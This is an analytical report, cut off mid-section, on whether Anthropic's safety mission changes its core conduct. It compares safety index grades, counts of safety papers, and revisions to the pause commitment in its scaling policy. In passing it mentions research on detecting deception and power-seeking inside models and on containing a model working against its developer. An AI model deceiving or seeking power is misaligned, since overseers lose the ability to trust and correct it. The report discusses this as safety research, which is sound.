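# Where a Safety Mission Changes an AI Developer's Conduct and Where It Does Not

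## Safety missions, kinds of conduct, and the difference between core and periphery

Some companies that build advanced AI say they exist to make it safe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best known. In July 2026, a panel of outside experts gave it the highest overall grade among nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on safety practices. In November, it sold $81 billion of shares to the public, the largest stock market debut on record according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

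A company can be more careful than its rivals and also raise more money than they do, and Anthropic argues that it could not do its safety work without building models near the highest capability available (the "frontier"). But if the mission changes what Anthropic publishes about its models and not how quickly it releases them, whom it sells them to or where its money comes from, then the mission affects much less than the company's account of itself suggests. Many critics suspect that this is the case, though some of the evidence goes against it.

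Testing it means looking at particular kinds of conduct, with rivals to compare. Seven have enough of a public record to use:

- safety research, meaning how much work a developer publishes on making models understandable and controllable;
- safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them;
- evaluation disclosure, meaning what a developer reveals about those tests (mostly in the "system card" that it publishes with a model) and whether it lets outsiders run tests of their own;
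- release pace, meaning how soon a finished model goes out, to whom, and whether the developer ever holds one back;
- lobbying, which takes in positions on bills and money spent on elections;
- military and state contracts, including any uses that the developer forbids to its government customers;
- capital raising, meaning who puts up the money, on what terms, and who controls the company afterwards.

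### Which developers count as safety-branded

In this report, a safety-branded developer is a company that says making advanced AI safe is a main reason it exists. The term applies whether or not the company lives up to that claim.

Anthropic fits the label easily. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts that its founders left OpenAI and set up the company in 2021 because they feared that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as the "PBC" in its name on its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) indicates, and such a company has to name a public benefit in its charter. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated benefit from papers that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware. The first version, from 2021, was "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".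 Every later version up to 2024 commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity".

On a plain reading, Anthropic's charter makes developing advanced AI part of the company's public benefit, with "responsibly" as a condition on how it does so. A company with this charter that stopped building AI would be neglecting part of its purpose, so the fact that Anthropic builds powerful models does not by itself show that it has betrayed its mission.

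The 318-page preliminary prospectus for Anthropic's listing uses the capitalised phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical column in the Los Angeles Times. The column also points out that Anthropic tells investors it cannot assure them that it will achieve the purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the risk of catastrophe from AI very seriously, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic wants credit for a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Neither reading settles much. The 42 mentions are good evidence of branding but poor evidence of anything else, and one would expect hedging from sincere and insincere companies alike, because companies write prospectuses with liability in mind.

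OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, partly count as developers with a safety mission, because safety was one of several founding purposes at each. OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity without needing to earn a return. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level general AI before it did. DeepMind's case is weaker because its founders spoke mostly of solving intelligence, though they reportedly asked for an ethics board as part of the sale to Google in 2014. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describe their purposes mainly in other terms.

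Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has a stronger claim to the label than any of these companies. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 after his own falling-out over OpenAI's direction. The company describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" in SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026). Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Choosing to sell nothing before reaching that goal is a decision about what to build, which is core to the business, so SSI is a counterexample to the suspicion that missions affect only the periphery. But there is almost no conduct to examine. SSI had released no model by late August 2026, when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* quoted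 an investor who expected the first within days. Its funding, which is visible, looks conventional enough. It has reportedly raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to figures from The Economist repeated in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*.

So the comparison rests largely on one company, which is a serious weakness. Anthropic differs from its rivals in more than its mission: it is younger than OpenAI and DeepMind, it has no advertising or social media business behind it, and its founders came out of a single research group. Any of these could produce a difference in conduct that an observer would wrongly attribute to the mission. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, its two closest rivals, may also understate the mission's effect, because both present themselves partly as safety-focused.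 Meta and xAI have less of this problem, but they are worse comparisons in most other respects.

### Core, periphery and decoupling

Sociologists' distinction between an organisation's core and peripheral features helps explain what "how far down" means. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Michael Hannan and John Freeman asked why organisations change so little, and identified four core features: stated goals, form of authority, core technology, and marketing strategy, which they defined broadly as the kinds of client an organisation serves and how it draws resources from its environment. They argued that changing any of the four is slow and raises the risk that the organisation will not survive. Peripheral features, such as the number of departments or layers of management, are much easier to change.

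Hannan and Freeman list stated goals among an organization's core features, so Anthropic's mission is core by their definition. The open question is whether the mission governs the other core features. Their list also includes sources of money, under marketing strategy, which is why capital raising is one of the seven kinds of conduct.

In this report, core strategy means a company's choices about what it builds, how fast, for whom and with whose money. This definition takes technology, clients and resources from Hannan and Freeman and adds speed, because AI developers compete directly on it. A peripheral practice is any activity that a company could change or drop without altering its core strategy.

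*Embedded Versus Peripheral Corporate Social Responsibility* (2013), by Herman Aguinis and Ante Glavas, makes a similar distinction. Embedded responsibility draws on what a company does best and is part of its strategy, routines and operations. Peripheral responsibility is separate from the business, like a donation or a volunteering day. This distinction is useful for activities that look like side projects but that the product has come to depend on. Some safety research is like this. A technique that makes a model follow its instructions reliably is both a safety result and a selling point, and a company that dropped it would have a worse product.

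The third idea, from John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), is decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it does. They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because funders, regulators and the public expect a proper organisation to have them. When the structures get in the way of daily work, the organisation tends to keep them but let the work depart from them. The gap can last without anyone lying, because people inside and outside assume good faith and do not inspect very closely.

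A parcel company might say that it exists to make deliveries safe. It prints a thorough safety handbook and pays for road-safety lessons in schools. Both are peripheral, because the company could stop them without disrupting its deliveries. The number of parcels per driver's shift is core, because the company's prices, wages and promises to customers all depend on it. If the company tells drivers in its handbook to rest every four hours but leaves no time for rest in the schedule, it has decoupled its policy from its practice. If it cuts the number of parcels per shift and loses customers as a result, the mission has changed its core conduct.

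A peripheral practice can still be sincere and do real good. In the example, the school lessons might save more lives than the shorter shifts. A company can also follow all its written policies, with no decoupling, even if none of them affects its core strategy.

By this distinction, release pace, military and state contracts, and capital raising belong to the core because they are decisions about how fast a developer moves, for whom it works and whose money it uses. Evaluation disclosure is peripheral, and so is most safety research, with the exception just described. Lobbying is also peripheral, since a developer could close its policy office and ship the same models, although a law it helped to pass might later restrict its own releases. Safety frameworks are harder to classify. Publishing one requires little of a developer, but it may contain a pause commitment, which is a promise to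 stop training or releasing a model when the required safeguards are missing. A developer that kept such a promise under pressure would be basing its core strategy on its framework.

This sorting should be fixed before the cases are examined. Otherwise, someone attached to the suspicion could reclassify each difference they found as peripheral, and nothing would ever count against the suspicion.

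### The AI Safety Index and the size of Anthropic's lead

The claim that Anthropic does better than its rivals on safety usually rests on the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Safe Superintelligence is not included because the institute mainly selects companies that have deployed highly capable models.

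The staff arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and passed it to seven reviewers. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving each company one letter grade per domain against an absolute standard rather than on a curve. They could weight the indicators as they chose, so a reviewer who thought one indicator mattered far more than the rest could base the grade on it. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domains to get each company's overall score.

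Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+ on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, and the other five companies all scored below 0.9. The top three are the only ones founded with some safety purpose, and the drop from third place to fourth (0.69 points) is larger than Anthropic's lead over the average of the two companies behind it (about 0.52). This could be a sign that even a partial safety mission affects conduct, but these three have also been building leading models for years, and such companies have more tests to run and more to report.

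Overall scores don't show which areas account for Anthropic's lead. The table below converts the institute's letter grades into numbers and subtracts the average of OpenAI and Google DeepMind from Anthropic's figure. In governance, for instance, Anthropic's B is worth 3.0, while OpenAI's C and Google DeepMind's C- are worth 2.0 and 1.7. Their average is 1.85, so the gap is 1.15. The gaps were calculated for this report and are not published by the institute.

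| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Average of the two rivals | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | B (3.0) | C (2.0) | C- (1.7) | 1.85 | 1.15 |
| Current harms | B- (2.7) | C (2.0) | C (2.0) | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| Information sharing | B+ (3.3) | B- (2.7) | B- (2.7) | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| Safety frameworks | B- (2.7) | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | 2.15 | 0.55 |
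| Existential safety | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) | D (1.0) | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| Risk assessment | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | 2.30 | 0.00 |

The Future of Life Institute seems to round its letter grades down. It gives Anthropic a C+ for a score of 2.66, just below the 2.7 where a B- starts, and all three companies' overall scores are slightly higher than the average of their letters. If it rounds the domain grades the same way, each gap in the table could be off by 0.3 or 0.4 in either direction. Even then, Anthropic would still lead in governance, current harms, information sharing and safety frameworks, but it might not in the other two domains. In risk assessment, the institute names OpenAI as the leader for its broader set of tests and more varied work with outside testers, so the zero in the table hides a small deficit for Anthropic.

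At first sight, the pattern fits the suspicion. The gap is widest in governance, where reviewers looked at a company's legal structure and its whistleblowing policies and record. There is no gap in risk assessment, where the institute asked them to judge the tests companies had carried out and disregard stated commitments. The result in existential safety is more awkward for Anthropic than either of these. That domain covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No domain is closer to the company's reason for existing, yet Anthropic earned a D+, the same grade as OpenAI. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the three leading companies, and attributed these companies' better marks to their research records and support for outside researchers.

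Current harms spoils the neatness. This domain covers safety performance on benchmarks, safeguards and real incidents, so it is about outcomes much more than paper, and Anthropic's lead in it is the second largest of the six. Part of that lead probably comes from the customers that Anthropic has. On benchmarks the reviewers placed OpenAI alongside it at the top. What pulled OpenAI and Google DeepMind down was lawsuits over self-harm and deaths among people who used chatbots. Anthropic's growth owes most to Claude Code, a tool for programmers, and it has 11,900 customers that each bring in at least $100,000 a year, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). A company that sells mainly to businesses has fewer chances to harm a vulnerable teenager, whatever its mission. (One might answer that the choice of customers is itself core strategy. That is true,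 but it would take evidence that Anthropic made the choice for safety's sake.)

### What the grades leave out

The index covers the seven kinds of conduct unevenly. All six indicators in risk assessment bear on evaluation disclosure. Safety frameworks have their own domain, with four indicators, and two indicators deal with safety research. Military use has one indicator, which the institute added in this edition. Policy engagement, which includes lobbying, also has one, while release pace and capital raising have none.

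A few indicators have some bearing on pace or money. Reviewers considered whether outsiders can test a model before its release, which can affect pace, and whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, which can affect money. They also marked companies down for weakening their pause commitments, but this assesses a promise about pace rather than the pace itself. None of the 37 indicators directly measures how fast a developer releases models or how much money it takes from investors who want a quick return.

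Even the two indicators that cover contested conduct can hardly change the overall score. If reviewers had weighted all the indicators within a domain equally, military use would be one of nine in current harms, or 1/54 of the overall score, and policy engagement would be one of ten in information sharing, or 1/60. Together they would make up about 3.5 percent. A company that fell from an A to an F on military use would lose 0.07 points overall, roughly a fifth of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Reviewers chose their own weights, so the true figures could be higher or lower, and nobody outside the panel can work them out because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

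The reviewers' comments support the same point. They criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", and it was the only company for which they explicitly weighed military work in the current harms grade, but it still got the best grade in that domain. The panel rated Anthropic's policy engagement as generally positive and that of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile to safety regulation, but the single letter grade for information sharing hides this difference too.

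A more general difficulty is the source of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute works mainly from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. It concedes that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Companies that publish a lot therefore have an advantage in every domain, including those that are not about publishing. If a safety mission only made a company write more about safety, the company would still score better. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own agenda. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

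The grades are decent evidence that Anthropic discloses more than its closest rivals and has a more detailed framework. They provide almost no evidence about the suspicion over core strategy, partly because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, more than five months before Anthropic's shares began trading.

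## Safety research: how much each developer publishes

The Future of Life Institute attributes Anthropic's first place in its July 2026 index partly to technical research. Outsiders can't easily check a grade for research, and several people have used a cruder measure, the number of papers. Anthropic ranks first, second or third among its rivals for the amount of safety research it publishes, depending on what is counted.

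### What the research looks like

Most technical safety research is about how to understand or control models whose behaviour nobody wrote line by line. In one branch, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal numbers. In May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second, simpler network to express each pattern of activity inside a Claude model as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of millions. Many of these entries, called features, matched concepts that a person would recognise. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that some of the features concerned unsafe code, bias, deception and power-seeking. Templeton's team could change the model's behaviour by turning a feature up or down. If the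 method worked well enough, a developer could look for signs of deception inside a model without having to trust its answers, though the team conceded that it had only made this plausible.

Anthropic's rivals were working on the same technique. Google DeepMind's researchers published improved versions of it in April and July 2024, and OpenAI's researchers applied it to GPT-4 in June.

In 2023, OpenAI's researchers also studied how people could supervise a model more capable than they are. They had no such model to experiment on, so they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labelled training examples for a much stronger one, and the researchers checked whether the strong model copied the weak model's mistakes. On language tasks, the strong model usually did better than the weak one, though not as well as it did when trained on correct labels. Some of Google DeepMind's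 work was more theoretical. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued, under simplifying assumptions, that a model's tendency to seek power could persist through training.

### Two attempts at a count

Delaney and colleagues counted safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers whose titles contained safety terms and whose first author worked at one of the three. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted best. Enhancing human feedback (finding better ways to train models on people's judgements) had 31 papers, interpretability had 19, robustness (making models behave acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs) had 10, and tests for dangerous capabilities and tendencies had 9. The other 11 fell into five smaller categories. Two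 other categories had no papers: risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and ways to limit the damage from a model that may be working against its developer.

Anthropic stood out in interpretability, where by this account it wrote 12 of 17 papers. (The same report lists 19 papers under that heading, so Anthropic's share was either 71 or 63 percent.)

Stein-Perlman (2024, *IAPS*) shared the count on the forum LessWrong. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected there that it missed about half of his company's interpretability output. He named three missing papers, two blog posts that he thought comparable to Anthropic posts in the count, and two more papers that would qualify under a generous definition. Including all seven would raise the total from 17 to 24 and reduce Anthropic's share to half.

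Oscar Delaney replied that neither of his searches had picked up the missing papers, and that adding them by hand for one company would be inconsistent. He had included the blog posts because he accepted each company's own definition of a paper, and Anthropic's website labels some of its short research updates as papers. Conmy's argument is stronger, because a consistent rule can still favour the company with the looser definition. However, nobody in the discussion looked for missing Anthropic papers, so the corrected share could be too low.

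Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) conducted a much broader survey in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, and used keywords and a language model to class 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Their definition includes problems that appear once a product is in use, which Delaney and colleagues had left out. They also split the credit for joint papers, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half of its citations. After this adjustment, the five companies had 255 safety papers to their credit, mostly on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and on testing.

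The table gives their adjusted figures for all generative AI research, then each company's rank for safety research alone. The ranks follow the order of the companies in Strauss and colleagues' charts, which appears to run from highest to lowest.

| Developer | All papers | All citations | Citations per paper | Rank by safety papers | Rank by safety citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 | 1 | 3 |
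| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 | 5 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 | 4 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 | 2 | 1 |

Anthropic ranks first for safety citations, but the ranking is unreliable because one paper could overturn it. Strauss and colleagues mention that their data seem to leave out a 2022 OpenAI paper by Long Ouyang and others on training models to follow instructions. That paper has about 13,000 citations, while Anthropic's papers of every kind have 8,127 combined. Strauss and colleagues use the Ouyang paper as an example of applied alignment work, and if it counts as safety research, OpenAI ranks first by a wide margin.

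The order changes again at the three big machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, where outside reviewers select the papers. Between 2019 and mid-2026, Google DeepMind's researchers wrote or co-wrote roughly twice as many safety papers there as Anthropic's, with OpenAI's in between. Anthropic publishes a lot of its research on its own websites instead, so conference papers probably understate its output. The other counts may overstate Anthropic's relative output because of the sources they used. Strauss and colleagues searched Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites directly and included their research blog posts, but relied on a database of academic papers for the other three companies.

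### What to divide the count by

A raw count of papers favours big organisations. Stein-Perlman's *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* says that a smaller lab should get more credit for publishing the same amount, but that the labs' size is too hard to measure. Stein-Perlman had also planned to ask safety researchers to score the papers for quality, but dropped the idea mainly because he expected trouble finding scorers.

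The figures from Strauss and colleagues allow a partial comparison of safety's share of each developer's published research. Anthropic had more safety papers than Microsoft, though it had only 62 papers of any kind and Microsoft had 369. Safety's share was therefore at least about six times as high at Anthropic as at Microsoft. Anthropic's share was also higher than OpenAI's, since it ranked higher for safety papers and the two had almost the same total, but the ranks alone don't show by how much. At Google DeepMind, safety made up at most 26 percent of output, even if its researchers wrote all 255 of the corporate safety papers.

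All these shares can mislead because they leave out unpublished research. Suppose, in a hypothetical year, company A publishes 40 safety papers and 20 others, while company B publishes 100 safety papers and 900 others. B publishes more safety papers, but they make up only 10 percent of its total, compared with 67 percent of A's. If A employs 1,000 people and B employs 5,000, A also publishes more safety papers per thousand employees, 40 to B's 20. Now suppose A has another 340 research projects that it keeps secret because they make its models more capable, while B keeps nothing secret. Safety is then 10 percent of the research at both companies, and A's published share is higher only because A withholds most of its other work.

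All real frontier developers are somewhat like company A. Finke ran into this problem in *How much of AI labs research is safety*, after trying to measure the share directly. Finke collected 86 posts from Anthropic's research page, 59 from OpenAI's blog and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, up to 2025, and had a Google Gemini model classify each as safety work or not, based on its title. Anthropic's share had fallen markedly, while OpenAI's had risen and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging by current output alone might rank it level with OpenAI.

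Readers found two faults with the data. Finke had missed a separate blog where Anthropic posts much of its alignment work, and one commenter gave 15 examples of what was missing, nearly all of them safety research. Another pointed out that Google DeepMind does a great deal of science unrelated to its Gemini models and is free to publish it, which lowers its safety share. The same commenter thought public data could not answer the question, because what matters is how much of the work on frontier language models is about safety, and companies publish little of their work on making those models more capable. This seems right, and it applies to the comparison with Microsoft too. Finke's downward trend for Anthropic might be real, or it might come from the missing blog or from Anthropic having more to announce about its products.

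Counting per employee avoids the secrecy problem but requires headcounts. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimates very roughly that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. If that is roughly right, a developer's safety output depends on a small group, and a few resignations could change the developer's rank.

Joint work is hard to count under any of these measures. Companies lend staff to MATS, a programme in which experienced researchers supervise newcomers, and a resulting paper may carry the programme's name instead of the company's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) recorded a high number of MATS mentors from Google DeepMind and only one from OpenAI. Anthropic was giving outside safety researchers free use of its models, typically $1,000 worth. The institute found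 no such support from Meta. A count by first author, like the one by Delaney and colleagues, does not credit a company for most of this support.

### Whether publishing costs anything

If safety research pays for itself, a lead in publications would be weak evidence that Anthropic's mission affects its conduct. Delaney and colleagues describe three ways it can pay for itself. A reputation for safety attracts customers and staff, some of the research helps a company comply with regulation, and some of it improves the product. Their example of research that improves the product is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also turned models that only continued text into models that respond to requests. Ouyang and colleagues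 describe a version that OpenAI later used in making ChatGPT.

The choice of topics fits this explanation fairly well. Human feedback and robustness, which both make models easier to sell, account for 41 of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues found. Three neglected topics had 3 papers between them: interactions between AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and simple demonstrations of misbehaviour on which researchers can test remedies. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more reason to study these three.

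A company that publishes a useful technique gives it to its competitors. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's AI publications between 2023 and 2024, and they cite Financial Times reporting that the company was withholding research to protect its competitive position. The commercial value of safety research explains why companies do it, but also gives them a reason to keep the results to themselves. Any commercial benefit from publishing must come mainly through reputation and recruitment.

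Anthropic's defenders can answer that its rivals have the same incentives and that one of them, OpenAI, probably publishes fewer safety papers. But OpenAI's safety papers have at least as many citations as Anthropic's if the Ouyang paper is included, and Google DeepMind does not publish less than Anthropic on the raw counts.

The evidence that a safety mission affects what a developer publishes is strongest for interpretability. The commercial case for this research is fairly weak, because customers barely notice it and it improves products only indirectly. It impresses the researchers a company wants to hire, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind hire from the same pool. Even with all of Conmy's additions, the two together had only as many interpretability papers as Anthropic, which was the smallest of the three companies at the time. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's focus may come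 from its own values and history rather than general corporate incentives.

It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's interpretability publishing comes from its values and how much from its history. Chris Olah, who had led interpretability research at OpenAI, was one of Anthropic's founders, and a company with Olah in it would probably have published on interpretability whatever its charter said. Stein-Perlman remarks that the value of a lab's research mostly shows whether good researchers want to work there, not how virtuous the lab is. That is a fair warning, but the founders left OpenAI over safety, so the mission helped determine who was at Anthropic, and it is reasonable to give it some credit for the interpretability work. These counts give no evidence that Anthropic gave up a sale or delayed a model to publish a paper.

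A company might also prefer not to publish on some subjects. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial uses, false statements by models and similar risks. Among papers from companies or universities on how models influence people's behaviour, they found none on addiction or on users forming relationships with chatbots. They acknowledge Anthropic's notable work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. But they criticise it for documenting fraud and political influence operations carried out with Claude without a matching investment in research on safeguards for deployed models. Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying how people use Claude, covered users of Anthropic's own app but not businesses that build on its models.

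In July 2026, the index's reviewers questioned both interpretability and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning, arguing that "detection is not prevention". Publishing more papers would not answer these doubts, because a developer that finds signs of deception inside a model still has to decide whether to release it. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection.

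## Safety frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

A developer uses a safety framework to make that decision in advance rather than in the week of a launch. Anthropic published the first such framework from a leading developer, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and had revised it eight times by July 2026. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop whenever the safeguards were missing.

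### From a capability to a consequence

Most frameworks follow the same five steps. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which covers familiar kinds of chemical and biological weapons, illustrates them.

1. The developer names a capability, in this case helping people to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
2. It sets a threshold. A model crosses this one if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to do so with a serious chance of catastrophic damage.
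3. It tests for the capability. Anthropic at first committed itself to particular tests. In October 2024, it switched to making a case, from whatever evidence it had, that a model was far enough below the threshold.
4. It requires a safeguard. Here it is a package called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which includes programs that screen conversations for weapons work, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the screening, and security against theft of the model.
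5. It says what happens if the safeguard is missing.

The first four steps have had real effects. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold then in force. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models that year for similar reasons. These steps take money and staff, but the fifth can cause a developer to lose its place among the leaders. Anthropic has changed the fifth step most.

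### The pause commitment before and after

The table lists what Anthropic promised to do if it lacked adequate safeguards. The 2023 wording comes from PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, and the rest comes from the policies themselves, including *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

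| Version | In effect from | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | The safety levels "implicitly" require Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fall behind |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | To delay certain models as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", or to match rivals if they all have strong safeguards |
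| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same, plus a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases |

The earlier promises also had exceptions, which version 3.0 made the general rule. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that readers could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and holds the company responsible for that impression.

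Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic and a careless rival are equally advanced, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no lead and the rival cannot make that argument. Anthropic is then free to continue in the kind of race that a pause commitment might have restrained. The promises also do not apply if Anthropic cannot tell how far along its rivals are.

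"Highly capable" refers only to the RSP's threshold for automated research, so neither delay promise covers the weapons threshold in the example above. Anthropic promises to keep its protections for that threshold at least as strong as they are now, but no longer commits to pausing if they fail.

The research threshold has changed twice since February. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By version 3.4, the threshold was met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. As an example of doubling, Anthropic says that if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two such years in one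 would be a gain of 81-fold. It adds that the second test would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall rate steady. Anthropic wants to catch the point at which AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically, and admits that this point has been hard to define. Under these tests, AI could take over a good deal of research before the delay promises could apply.

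Smaller revisions had already loosened the policy. Anthropic reports in its version history that it fell short of the 2023 text in a few ways. For instance, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and the October 2024 version extended the testing interval from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that theft was less likely to lead to this.

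Each of these changes is defensible on its own, and some others made the policy stricter, such as the threshold for AI research added in October 2024. But a framework is still a weak constraint if its author can revise it at will shortly before it would bind.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic presents the 2026 change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the rest carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky gives the further reason that some of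 the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

This is a serious argument, and a unilateral pause could well make things worse. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, and it could have made the same argument when it made the promise. In hindsight, it seems to have been betting that other developers would make the same pledge, and that expectation has since changed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company's announcement, in which Anthropic said it had hoped that policies like the RSP would become industry standards or shape laws, and that only some of this had happened.

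Mowshowitz's main concern is trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that people relied on the old commitments and that breaking them makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments, though he thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking the promise in practice. His second post, *Dive Into The Details*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it whenever it likes and readers have to trust its judgement.

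Mowshowitz also points to a difficulty in how Anthropic laid out the new policy. For each threshold, one column lists what Anthropic itself plans to do, and another lists what the whole industry would need to do to keep the risk low. For models that could help create novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. The industry column calls for security roughly at level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. Unless Anthropic does more than it plans, it will fall short of what it believes safety requires. Mowshowitz cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that this would mean voluntary self-governance had largely failed. Anthropic could truthfully answer that it never thought one company's safeguards could be enough, but that would not explain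 why its own should be weaker than the ones it recommends.

In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute blames AI companies for the AI race. He argues that they spent years stalling regulation and could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. That complaint fits Anthropic less well than some of its rivals, since Anthropic has backed some rules on transparency and safeguards.

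### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

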